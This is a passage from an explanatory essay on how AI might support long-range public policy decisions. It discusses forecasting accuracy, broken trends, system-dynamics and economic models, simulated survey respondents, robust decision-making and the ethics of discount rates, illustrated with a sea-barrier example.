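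Still, the study is good evidence against the view that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. It also suggests asking whether the causes of what is being forecast, by a person or an AI, are regular enough to learn. Sea level probably depends on more regular causes than where people will choose to live a century from now. But the study didn't test causal forecasts, which another commentator, Poast, considered more useful to policymakers. Policymakers would want to know, for example, how the chance of an Iranian bomb would change if America eased sanctions or threatened an attack.

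Better AI can't remove uncertainty that comes from chance, and nobody knows how much of that there is. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sports results and film revenues. This could mean that forecasters were already near the limit, but the essay points out that sports leagues deliberately keep matches unpredictable. It gives about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best humans. Even if that is right for events a few months away, chance may matter far more over a century.

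### Trends that break and trends that speed up

Many long-range forecasts depend on whether a trend will continue. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested AI models on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as infections in an epidemic. In the strategy game Freeciv, more capable models forecast better 30 turns ahead but worse 210 turns ahead, with the correlation between capability and accuracy falling from +0.67 to −0.42. Forecasts of American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962 showed the same pattern, with a correlation of +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead.

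The stronger models detected the growth and extended it further, so their high-end estimates were much too high when the growth stopped. In forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 identified currency reform as something that could end the hyperinflation, but still extended the trend to a figure about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions hid this weakness. If the question is whether infections will pass 10,000, a model that predicts a billion gets the same score as one that predicts 20,000 with equal confidence. ForecastBench and most similar tests use yes-or-no questions, so a good score on them doesn't rule out the problem.

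The finding has limits because, apart from the measles data, Merrill and colleagues chose real cases where the trend was known to have broken. The models were also usually given numbers with no description of what they measured. Adding a sentence saying that the numbers tracked a communicable disease shrank the measles correlation at twenty weeks from −0.50 to −0.08 among the models compared, though naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. A full forecasting system that can search for news might also do better.

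Forecasters have made the opposite mistake with AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

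Forecasts that start from a base rate fail when a field speeds up, because the base rate comes from the slower years. Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that the failure may be less serious than it looks, because AI milestones tend to arrive together and a long list of misses could be one mistake counted many times. That is a fair defense of the forecasters' general skill, but it would not help a government that had based its pension plans on the mistake. Telling an AI to assume rapid progress doesn't fix the problem. The institute's researchers said the AI then raises every AI-related estimate without working out what would follow.

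The same tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so expecting faster change everywhere would also be unsafe. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A long-range forecast should therefore state which trends it extends, why they are likely to last and what could end them.

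### Models trained only on old text

Backtesting on past decades can test an AI's long-range forecasts without a decades-long wait, but a modern model's training data includes what happened in those decades. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev developed checks for this problem in economic forecasting. Another solution is to train a model only on text written before the test period.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a language model on English text published before 1931. They then measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were, given the model's predictions. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is an early and indirect measure of foresight. A description of a television broadcast might score as surprising simply because the words were rare in 1930,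 and the test doesn't produce a probability of the event itself that anyone could score.

The model's direct predictions are easier to judge. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks ...* reports that the model predicted a Europe of a billion people and steamships taking ten days from London to New York. It rated a second world war unlikely, as plenty of people in 1930 would have, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though its predictions included warnings of tensions between China and Japan and elsewhere.

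We can infer little about today's best systems from these failures. The model has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its developers were still planning a successor at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. They estimate they could collect over a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Poor scans make the problem worse. In their experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Automatically cleaning the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70%.

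A successful forecast would also be hard to trust because some later text got through the filters, including information about Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such text can get through because old books can have modern introductions and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. The developers also used modern Claude models to train the conversational version, which may have passed on modern ideas. Even a larger model trained without any later text could be tested against only one twentieth century, which isn't enough to tell which events were likely and which happened by chance.

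### Substitutes for waiting

Officials can run consistency checks immediately. The chance of a flood by 2100 can't be lower than the chance of one by 2050. A constant 1% risk each year, independent of other years, adds up to 63.4% over a century:

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 0.634

An AI that gives 1% for each year and 20% for the century should have to explain the difference. Its plain and conditional forecasts must also be consistent with each other. In the barrier example, the plain forecast of about 27% is the average of 36.5% and 17%, because the country is equally likely to build or not. AI forecasters that are more consistent tend to be more accurate on questions that have resolved. But consistency checks can only expose bad forecasts. In the original sea barrier case, the officials' 0.6 and the AI's 0.8 could both pass every such check.

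Short-term indicators provide real-world evidence. The AI and the officials could each forecast the local sea level in 2030 and 2035, along with the number of severe storms and the cost of building the barrier. This helps only if their disagreement about the distant flood also leads them to make different short-term forecasts. If both expect the same sea level in 2035, measuring it won't show who is right about the following century.

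Forecasting an indicator that mostly follows its past trend is also a weak test of skill. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that only 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, and that on those questions individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend. An AI's short-term forecasts should therefore be tested against the same two rules before anyone treats those forecasts as evidence of long-range skill.

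The institute also tested whether early accuracy in the tournament could help settle arguments about the distant future. It compared participants' scores on the resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. An official therefore couldn't have used these scores to choose between the optimists and the pessimists. Short-range skill may still be useful over longer periods, since nobody yet knows whose estimates for 2100 are right. More of the questions resolve in 2030, when the institute can check whether the forecasters who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight.

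## Checking models of economies, societies and climate

Officials use system models to trace the effects of a long-term policy through an economy or an ecosystem. People are bad at following such chains of effects without help. AI does better in some simple exercises, but running a system with known rules is much easier than predicting how a society will respond to something new.

### Stocks, flows and delays

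A *stock* is an accumulated quantity, and *flows* add to it or drain it. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of a pollutant. Each year a town discharges 10 tonnes into it and a river carries 5 away. After the first year, the town cuts its discharge by one tonne every year.

| Year | Tonnes discharged | Tonnes carried away | Tonnes in the lake at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 105 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 112 |
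| 5 | 6 | 5 | 115 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 115 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 114 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 109 |

Pollution keeps rising for years after the cuts begin, until the discharge has halved. A *delay* makes this harder to manage. If measurements take two years to reach the town, it first learns of a fall at the end of year 9. By then it has cut its discharge to 2 tonnes, although 5 would have stopped the rise.

*Feedback* occurs when a stock affects its own flows. If the pollutant kills reeds that clean the water, more pollution means less cleaning and therefore still more pollution.

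Many educated people fail even the version without feedback. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, showed 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. Almost all could tell when the most people entered (96%) and left (95%), but only 44% could tell when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. Finding the fullest minute needs no arithmetic, because a store fills up as long as more people enter than leave. Yet 29% chose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, as if the number of people inside had to peak when the net inflow did.

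The same mistake leads people to think that greenhouse gas concentrations will fall as soon as emissions do. When Cronin and colleagues wrote, emissions added the gases to the atmosphere about twice as fast as natural processes removed them, so a small cut would only have slowed the build-up.

However, *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* reports that most participants solved stock-flow problems when they received them in words. Some officials may therefore benefit more from a better briefing than from an AI.

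### How AI does with the same kinds of problem

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas gave three AI models the exams from a course on stocks, flows and feedback. ChatGPT 5.2 scored 78 on the midterm and 72 on the final, Gemini 3 scored 76 on both, and DeepSeek scored 60 and 67. The 28 students averaged 67 and 59. But on the midterm question that required drawing a stock's path from its flows, the students averaged 91 and the models scored 80, 60 and 13. The models tended to describe the curve, mostly sensibly, instead of drawing it. Two exams are too few to establish a difference in ability, though the students' average of 91 suggests that people can learn this skill.

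The Beer Game tests whether an AI that can describe a system can also manage it. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much beer to order. They pay for unsold stock and for late deliveries. Orders and shipments take time to arrive, and only the shop sees what customers buy. Players often forget about beer already on its way, so a small change in demand at the shop can cause large swings in orders at the factory.

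In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with 12 cohorts of students. Teams using older models had roughly twice the students' costs. Newer models did better, and the best set-up, which gave the small model Qwen-3 4B shared demand data and spending limits, cut costs by up to 80%.

Costs varied widely around these averages. Without these aids, the standard deviation over 30 games with identical customer demand ranged from 26% to 52% of the average cost, depending on the model. GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average. Taking a majority vote among 100 answers for each order didn't help, because the models repeated the same errors. A simple spending cap cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%, and further training on the game improved reliability most. A brewery might tolerate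 an occasional bad year in return for a good average, but a good average is less reassuring to a country reforming its pensions, because it can't repeat the reform many times.

The Beer Game also supplies the rules and the goal, but for a real policy, someone has to work out what affects what. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) tested how well AI builds models of cause and effect. When a text spelled out every causal link between things with made-up names, the AI models correctly turned it into a diagram in 83% to 100% of tests. They did much worse when they had to identify the mechanisms that experts consider essential in real situations, such as a pandemic. None passed more than one of the three tests that required a causal diagram, although some passed two of three when building a model with equations.

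The AI models passed 52% to 63% of the 46 tests on building models with equations. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the errors in all seven faulty models when asked to discuss them, but passed only three of seven tests when using the tool for building models. The newest systems tested are no longer the strongest available, and several categories contain only a few tests. Metcalf and Schoenberg report no human scores, so their results cannot show whether AI builds models better or worse than people do.

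Officials have good reason to ask an AI to build a model. If it simulates a pension reform, they can change an assumption and see whether the recommendation changes, whereas if it only recommends the reform, they can only read its reasons.

### World3 and the problem of fitting the past

Governments received policy advice based on a computer model of the whole world long before language models existed. World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), grew out of earlier work by the engineer Jay Forrester. In the model, as *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) describes it, more food and industrial output increase the population, but industry also uses up a finite stock of resources and creates pollution, which reduces food production. In the standard run, population and industrial output grow beyond what the planet can support and then collapse. Donella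 Meadows and her co-authors recommended ending growth before that happened.

The conclusion follows largely from combining accelerating growth with fixed limits. A resource that would last 250 years at today's rate of use would last only about 60 if use grew by 4% a year. Doubling the resource would add just 16 years.

Critics at the University of Sussex reran the model in 1973 with technology that kept improving, and found they could postpone the collapse indefinitely. If industry needs 5% less of the resource per unit of output each year, total use shrinks despite the 4% growth, and the resource never runs out. The dispute was about whether technology can keep improving that quickly. World3 could not resolve this because its users had to enter the rate of improvement as an assumption.

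According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*, earlier comparisons of the model with real-world data had used the 1972 version, so Gaya Herrington tested four scenarios from the 2004 version. In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) found that the two scenarios closest to the data both showed growth halting within about a decade. One then showed a collapse caused by pollution, and the other a milder decline. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, but the differences in fit were rarely big.

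This is weak support for any particular policy. Decades of data could not clearly distinguish scenarios that end in collapse from those that don't, because they differ mainly in what happens after growth stops, and growth hasn't stopped yet. Some of the most important quantities are also hard to check. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, single out non-renewable resources and persistent pollution.

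*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model's inputs to match recent data more closely. The new version still projected a collapse in the coming decade, but its peaks were higher and came a few years later. A blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, points out that this version implied a marked economic slump by 2025, and that car production has not followed its curve for industry. Cars are only one product, so this is a weak test. Still, if each recalibration moves the peak a few years later, the model can keep fitting past data without ever having predicted anything correctly.

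An AI could have done the recalibration faster and tried far more combinations of inputs. But it would have had the same data, which contain no example of a world economy reaching these limits.

AI models of the climate face a similar problem. Google's NeuralGCM combines physical equations with a neural network trained on past weather, and its developers cautioned in 2024 that it did not extrapolate to climates very different from today's. Conventional climate models rely more heavily on physical laws, which will still hold on a warmer planet. Economic models have no equally dependable laws, because people can change their behaviour when a government changes its policy.

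### The Lucas critique and the AI Economist

The economist Robert Lucas set out this problem in 1976, and it is now called the *Lucas critique*. Suppose a typical worker has been saving 4,000 a year for retirement. The government plans a compulsory scheme that sets aside another 3,000, and its model predicts total savings of 7,000. But workers saved 4,000 because they expected little from the state. If they respond to the scheme by saving 2,000 less themselves, the total is only 5,000. The model described past saving accurately but overstated the reform's effect by a factor of three, predicting an increase of 3,000 instead of 1,000.

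The modeller has to represent why people save, then work out what they would do under the reform's new rules. More data from before the reform can't replace this work, and neither can a more powerful AI that only learns patterns in those data.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, tried to do this for income tax. They built a small simulated world in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. An agent's wellbeing in the simulation is

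u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the agent's money, L is the total work it has done, and η determines how quickly extra money loses its value to the agent. A separate AI planner sets tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally. Both the agents and the planner learn by trial and error. The agents first practise under random taxes so that they can respond sensibly once the planner starts looking for better ones.

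The researchers first tested the AI planner in a much simpler economy, in which each agent makes a single choice about how much to work. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax rates in this case, and the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the larger world with four agents, the planner scored 8% higher than Saez's formula on a weighted average of the agents' wellbeing, and 12% higher on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, it scored 2% and 8.6% higher.

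The planner did better because the formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, taxing the best builder more heavily made it buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the poorest agents. The agents also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years, which nobody had programmed them to do.

Zheng and colleagues claim that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the agents adapt to every new tax. This is true inside the simulation, but the critique still applies to anything the modellers left out. Real people can also emigrate, hide income or vote the government out, and their preferences may differ from those the modellers gave the agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that the planner's advantage depends on people having no responses beyond those in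 the model.

The advantage also depends on the chosen goal. Saez's tax rates always scored higher than a version of the American tax system on average wellbeing, but often scored lower on equality multiplied by productivity. The "optimal tax" an official receives from such an AI system therefore depends on somebody's view of what taxes are for.

The planner's rates would also be hard to defend in a parliament, because they were highest on middle incomes and the researchers could give no intuitive explanation for them. The researchers wrote that the results were not ready for real policy. A follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also declined to endorse using its AI-made policies.

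### Language models in place of people

Language models can also represent behaviour, because they are trained on a great deal of what people write. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes the usual method. A researcher gives the model a short description of a person, perhaps including age, politics and the version of the experiment that person is in, and the model produces that person's likely answer. Repeating this for thousands of invented people produces a survey within hours. A ministry could test a dozen versions of a pension reform this way before asking any real pensioners.

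*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes an encouraging early result, in which Argyle and colleagues used answers simulated by AI models to reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. Later studies found that simulated answers misrepresented how much people differ, both across the population and within groups, and that the models' answers were closer to the opinions of some groups than others. The answers could also change with the order and labelling of the options.

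Simulated experiments have a related weakness. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models as managers in a published Beer Game experiment, among other tests, and found that the models generally predicted effects but not the distribution of responses. For example, a model may correctly predict that sharing information reduces costs on average but misjudge how widely people's decisions vary.

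Variation matters a great deal in long-term policy. If most of a country supports a sea barrier but fishing villages would fight it in court for 20 years, an accurate national average would give the government false confidence. A new policy also raises the problem that Lucas identified, because the model learned from what people wrote under existing policies. In addition, a person's answer to a survey may differ from what they do when the policy costs them money.

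Simulated respondents are therefore most useful for finding confusing survey questions or raising objections that officials hadn't thought of. Before relying on their answers, a ministry should survey real people on some of the same questions and compare the results for each group the policy affects. It should also shuffle the answer options, since a real shift in opinion should appear whatever their order.

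### Forecasts that change the outcome

People react to forecasts as well as to policies. Suppose a coastal town has an 80% chance of serious flood damage if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast makes residents move away or raise their floors, and the more alarming it is, the more they do. If the published probability is p, the actual chance of damage becomes

0.8 − 0.5p

Publishing a forecast of 80% lowers the chance to 40%. The forecast then looks far too pessimistic, although it was right about what the chance would have been without publication, and publishing it protected the town. Only a published forecast of about 53% matches the resulting chance, because 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.53 is also about 0.53.

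World3 raises the same difficulty. *The Limits to Growth* presented the model's forecasts partly to get governments to prevent a collapse. If no collapse comes, that could mean either that the model was wrong or that people acted on the forecasts.

Some forecasts cause what they predict. If a trusted AI reports that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, whereas a reassuring forecast might have kept the bank open. Either forecast would have been accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing which to publish.

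An AI's past record may not reveal this problem. In a backtest, nobody at the time could have seen the system's forecasts and reacted to them. If governments start to rely on the system, its forecasts will influence the events it predicts, and its old record will become a less reliable guide to its accuracy.

### Choosing a policy that works across many models

If several models fit the past equally well, officials can look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, developed this approach, called *robust decision-making*. They test each option against many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails badly, change the option to reduce those failures, and test it again.

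One common measure is *regret*, which is how much more an option costs in a given future than the best option for that future. Suppose the country with the sea barrier could also build a low barrier and raise it later. The table shows the total cost of construction and flood damage, in billions, for three rates of sea-level rise. It ignores the timing of these costs, which involves a question of value.

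| Option | Slow rise | Medium rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 2 | 40 | 100 | 88 |
| Low barrier, raised if necessary | 4 | 11 | 17 | 5 |
| High barrier now | 10 | 10 | 12 | 8 |

Suppose the officials put the chances of a slow, medium and fast rise at 60%, 30% and 10%, while the AI puts them at 10%, 30% and 60%. On average, the low barrier is cheaper by 2.8 billion using the officials' figures, and the high barrier is cheaper by 2.7 billion using the AI's. The low barrier has the smallest regret whoever is right, so the government can reasonably choose it without deciding whom to believe. Both sets of figures also rule out building no barrier, which may be the most useful result.

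This approach still requires judgement, because someone has to choose which futures to include. If they add one in which the sea rises too quickly for builders to raise the low barrier in time, the low barrier might cost 60 billion and the high one 20 billion. The low barrier's largest regret would then be 40 billion, making the high barrier the safer choice. An official who thinks that future is absurd will object to letting it determine which barrier is built.

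AI could help most with the labour. It can draft models, run options through thousands of futures, search for the conditions that make a favoured policy fail, and suggest changes. Human analysts can rarely test so many combinations. None of this requires the AI to predict which future will happen, so it depends less on the AI's accuracy than deferring to a single forecast would.

But a thousand models built by one AI are not independent of each other. In the Beer Game, Long and colleagues found that asking for 100 answers did not correct the AI's repeated errors. If an AI wrongly assumes that people never move towards a protected coast, it may build that assumption into every model, and a policy could then look robust because all the models share the same mistake. Officials should include models by other teams, preferably ones who disagree about how the system works. Metcalf and Schoenberg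 report that they have not yet tested whether AI tools can express such alternative perspectives.

### Questions for a model-based recommendation

Officials can put these questions to whoever built the model, whether a person or an AI.

- What does the model assume will stay the same, and could the policy change it? For a pension reform, the assumptions about how much people save and when they retire need the closest look.
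- Has anything like this policy happened before? If not, ask for a rival model that fits the past about as well and recommends something else. Failing to find one after a serious search is mildly reassuring.
- Which assumption would reverse the recommendation if it were wrong, and by how much would it have to be wrong? A barrier that pays for itself only if the sea rises by more than a metre needs better evidence than one that pays for itself at 20 centimetres.
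- What can the simulated people do? If they can't move house, avoid tax or vote, the model will probably overestimate how well the policy works.
- What is the model trying to maximise, and who chose that? Rerunning it with a different goal shows how much of the recommendation comes from the goal.
- How much do the results vary when the same AI repeats the whole exercise from the beginning? The worst result matters as well as the average.
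- How will people react if the government publishes the forecast?
- Can a team with no stake in the answer obtain the model, change it and run it without the AI that built it? If not, the government is relying on the AI's word about its own work.

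## Separating questions of fact from questions of value

Even a perfect model can't determine what a policy should aim for. A popular solution is to leave questions of fact to AI and questions of value to people. Schneier (2025) makes this division in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*. He would take the more accurate AI "in a second" to judge whether a tumour is cancerous, but he thinks immigration policy has no single right answer because it depends on what a society values. Proposals to vote on values and bet on beliefs rely on the same division. If this division works, a minister can defer to an AI on the facts and keep full control over the values.

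In the sea barrier case, spending 10 billion now would prevent a loss of 100 billion from a flood in 100 years. The officials estimate the chance of that flood at 0.6, and the AI estimates it at 0.8. A minister who accepts the AI's estimate still can't tell whether to build the barrier.

### The barrier at three discount rates

She also needs a discount rate, the yearly rate at which she scales down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. At a rate r, a loss L that comes t years from now has a present value of

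L / (1 + r)^t

At 2%, the divisor after 100 years is about 7.24, so the loss of 100 billion is worth about 13.8 billion today. Multiplying this by the chance of the flood gives the barrier's expected benefit, which she can compare with its cost of 10 billion. All amounts in the table are in billions.

| Discount rate | Present value of the loss | Expected benefit at 0.6 | Expected benefit at 0.8 | Forecasts that favour building |
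|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 24.9 | 14.9 | 19.9 | Both |
| 2% | 13.8 | 8.3 | 11.0 | Only the AI's |
| 5.5% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.38 | Neither |

Of these three rates, only 2% falls in the range where the choice of forecast matters, which is about 1.8% to 2.1%. Below that range both forecasts justify the barrier, and above it neither does. Above about 2.3%, the barrier would not be worth building even if the flood were certain, so a better flood forecast would not change the decision of a minister who had settled on 3%.

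Real policies are similarly sensitive to the discount rate. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, point to the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In the first Trump administration's calculations, raising the rate from 3% to 7% cut this figure by a factor of seven. The paper also cites a US National Academy of Sciences report, which found that the best climate policy depends as much on the discount rate as on scientific uncertainty about the effects of climate change.

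### The Ramsey rule

Economists often build the rate from three numbers, using a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is *pure time preference*, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η determines how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer.

The formula follows from assuming that an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η) to someone who already consumes c. If η is 1, a person who consumes twice as much gains half as much from the extra unit, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. After t years of growth at rate g, consumption is e^(gt) times what it was, so an extra unit is worth e^(−ηgt) times as much as today. Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−δt), giving e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which is discounting at a rate of δ + ηg.

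Dasgupta (2006) separates the two ethical choices in the formula, δ and η. δ sets how we trade off our wellbeing against that of future people, given that they will live later. η sets how we trade off the wellbeing of different people, regardless of when they live. Growth is a matter of fact, so an AI that forecasts growth well could help to set the rate. If δ is 0.1% and η is 1, growth of 1.3% gives a rate of 1.4%, and the barrier is worth building under both flood forecasts. If growth is 2.3%, the rate is 2.4%, and the barrier is not worth building under either forecast. The AI's economic forecast could therefore affect the decision more than its flood forecast.

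Uncertainty about growth also lowers the discount rate, because people have reason to save for a future that may turn out poor. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives a version of the rule that subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ², where σ² is the variance of growth. It cites an estimate that this lowers the rate by about one percentage point on average worldwide. That estimate is more than three times the width of the range in which the barrier forecasts lead to different decisions.

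### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the 2006 Stern Review, a report to the British government by the economist Nicholas Stern that called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus favoured a slower start.

| | Pure time preference (δ) | Weight on inequality (η) | Growth (g) | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
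| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |

Drupp and colleagues put Nordhaus's long-term discount rate at 4.5%, which follows from his other parameters if growth slows to 1.5%. At that rate, the flood loss is worth about 1.2 billion today, so the barrier still fails the cost-benefit test.

Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that Stern's case for immediate emissions cuts depended on a near-zero rate of time preference combined with a particular assumption about the value of consumption. Stern's rate was 0.1% a year, which he included only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. That rate gives wellbeing a century from now about 90% of the weight of wellbeing today, while Nordhaus's 1.5% gives it about 23%.

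Agreeing on pure time preference, which gets most of the attention, would not settle the barrier case. Replacing Nordhaus's 1.5% with Stern's 0.1% lowers his discount rate only to 4.1%, at which the loss is worth 1.8 billion. The weight on inequality matters at least as much, and its effect can be unexpected. If future people will be richer than we are, someone who cares more about inequality should spend less on them. Doubling Stern's η to 2 raises his discount rate to 2.7%, at which neither forecast justifies the barrier.

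### An ethical choice or a market rate

Stern treated the rate as an ethical choice. People who set δ at or near zero argue that a person's date of birth has no moral importance, and Ramsey called any other view "ethically indefensible". *Discounting disentangled* reports that zero was the most common answer among experts, though the median was 0.5%.

*Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* defends a positive rate by arguing that people may give more weight to those closer to them, a view it traces to David Hume and attributes to most of the public. Parents do care more about their children than about their descendants in the 23rd century, but closeness doesn't fade at a steady yearly rate. Hardly anyone feels much closer to people living 200 years from now than to people living 300 years from now, yet a δ of 1.5% gives the earlier group more than four times the weight.

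Nordhaus instead inferred the rate from people's behavior, particularly the returns they earn on investments. On this view, a government that builds the barrier leaves future people worse off than one that invests the money. If the 10 billion earned 5.5% a year for a century, it would grow to about 2,100 billion, enough to pay for the flood 21 times over.

That argument works only if somebody keeps the money invested for 100 years and then gives it to the flood victims. If a later government spends it on something else, the victims get neither the barrier nor the money. Market returns also mostly reflect how people trade off spending within their own lives, and unborn people have no part in setting them. *Discounting Nordhaus* argues that a planner who infers the discount rate from returns on capital adopts the preferences of capital owners. This conclusion depends on a particular theory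 of saving, but even someone who doubts the theory can ask why investors' choices should decide how much a flood in the next century matters. An AI could estimate market returns very accurately without answering that question.

### Agreement on 2%

Experts disagree less about the discount rate than the dispute suggests. Drupp and colleagues asked more than 200 experts what rate to use for periods of more than 100 years. Their answers ranged from 0% to 10%, but the median was 2%, and over three-quarters found 2% acceptable. Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers and got 29 replies. Only 15 of the philosophers gave any numbers, and all but one of those who gave an acceptable range included 2%.

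At a discount rate of 2%, whether to build the barrier depends on whether the AI's forecast is used, which seems to favour deferring to the AI on the facts. At 1%, the barrier is worth building under both forecasts, and at 3% under neither. Although 92% of the experts Drupp surveyed would accept some rate between 1% and 3%, that agreement is too loose to establish that the AI's forecast would change the decision.

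The two groups also gave different reasons for their answers. Economists mostly wanted technical improvements to the standard method, while philosophers were more likely to reject adding up wellbeing in this way. One philosopher would set η at zero when the present generation wrongfully harms a later one, as with climate change, and at 1.5 otherwise. This distinction is sensible because a victim's wealth does not excuse the harm. If today's emissions cause the flood and δ is also zero, the discount rate is zero and the full 100 billion counts.

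A minister who can't choose between Stern and Nordhaus might try averaging them. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, doubted Stern's low rate but stressed how unsure economists are about which rate to use. To account for that uncertainty, he averaged the present values instead of the rates. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be right, the average present value of the loss is 12.7 billion, which is equivalent to using a single rate of about 2.1%. The expected benefit is then 7.6 billion on the officials' forecast and 10.15 billion on the AI's, so the AI's forecast is just enough to change the decision. Averaging makes sense if the uncertainty is about future market returns. It is less clear that anyone can average two moral views this way, or why each should get half the weight.

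### When the evidence is strong enough

So far we have treated the AI's 0.8 as purely factual. The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave a reason to doubt that facts and values separate so neatly. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*.

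The required confidence is easy to calculate in a simple case. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis does harm A and wrongly rejecting it does harm B, accepting it is better only when its probability is above

A / (A + B)

If approving a poisonous drug is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the evidence of safety must reach 99%.

The argument applies even to Schneier's tumour. To call a borderline tumour cancerous, somebody has to weigh the risk of missing a cancer against the risk of needless surgery. A more accurate AI will face fewer borderline cases but still needs a threshold for them. The decision to build the sea barrier also needs a threshold. At a discount rate of 1.4%, building is justified only if the chance of a flood is above 40%, and at 2%, only if it is above 72%. An AI that summarises the risk as "high enough to act on" has already assumed a discount rate, perhaps without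 stating it.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose they test a batch of polio vaccine. The evidence that it is free of live virus might be good enough for a vet inoculating a monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child, so no single verdict can suit both. In his view, the scientists should report one probability and let the vet and the doctor each weigh the consequences.

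Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. His argument is the stronger one. A forecaster can give 0.8 as her degree of belief without first deciding that she has enough evidence for exactly 0.8, and her expected Brier score is best when she reports her actual degree of belief, whatever is at stake. Jeffrey did admit that his view had serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities.

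A stronger answer to Jeffrey is that values can influence the work done before a probability is calculated. *Inductive Risk* sets out the philosopher Heather Douglas's version of this argument, in which the practical consequences of error should influence how much evidence scientists require. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* argues that scientists already weigh these consequences when they formulate the evidence. Suppose the estuary's tide records contain one extremely high reading from 1911, which could be a real storm surge or a faulty gauge. The estimated chance of a flood is 0.8 with the reading and 0.6 without it. An analyst who fears an unexpected flood more than a wasted barrier has a reason to keep the reading. This choice could explain the whole disagreement between the AI and the officials, but the minister would see only the two probabilities.

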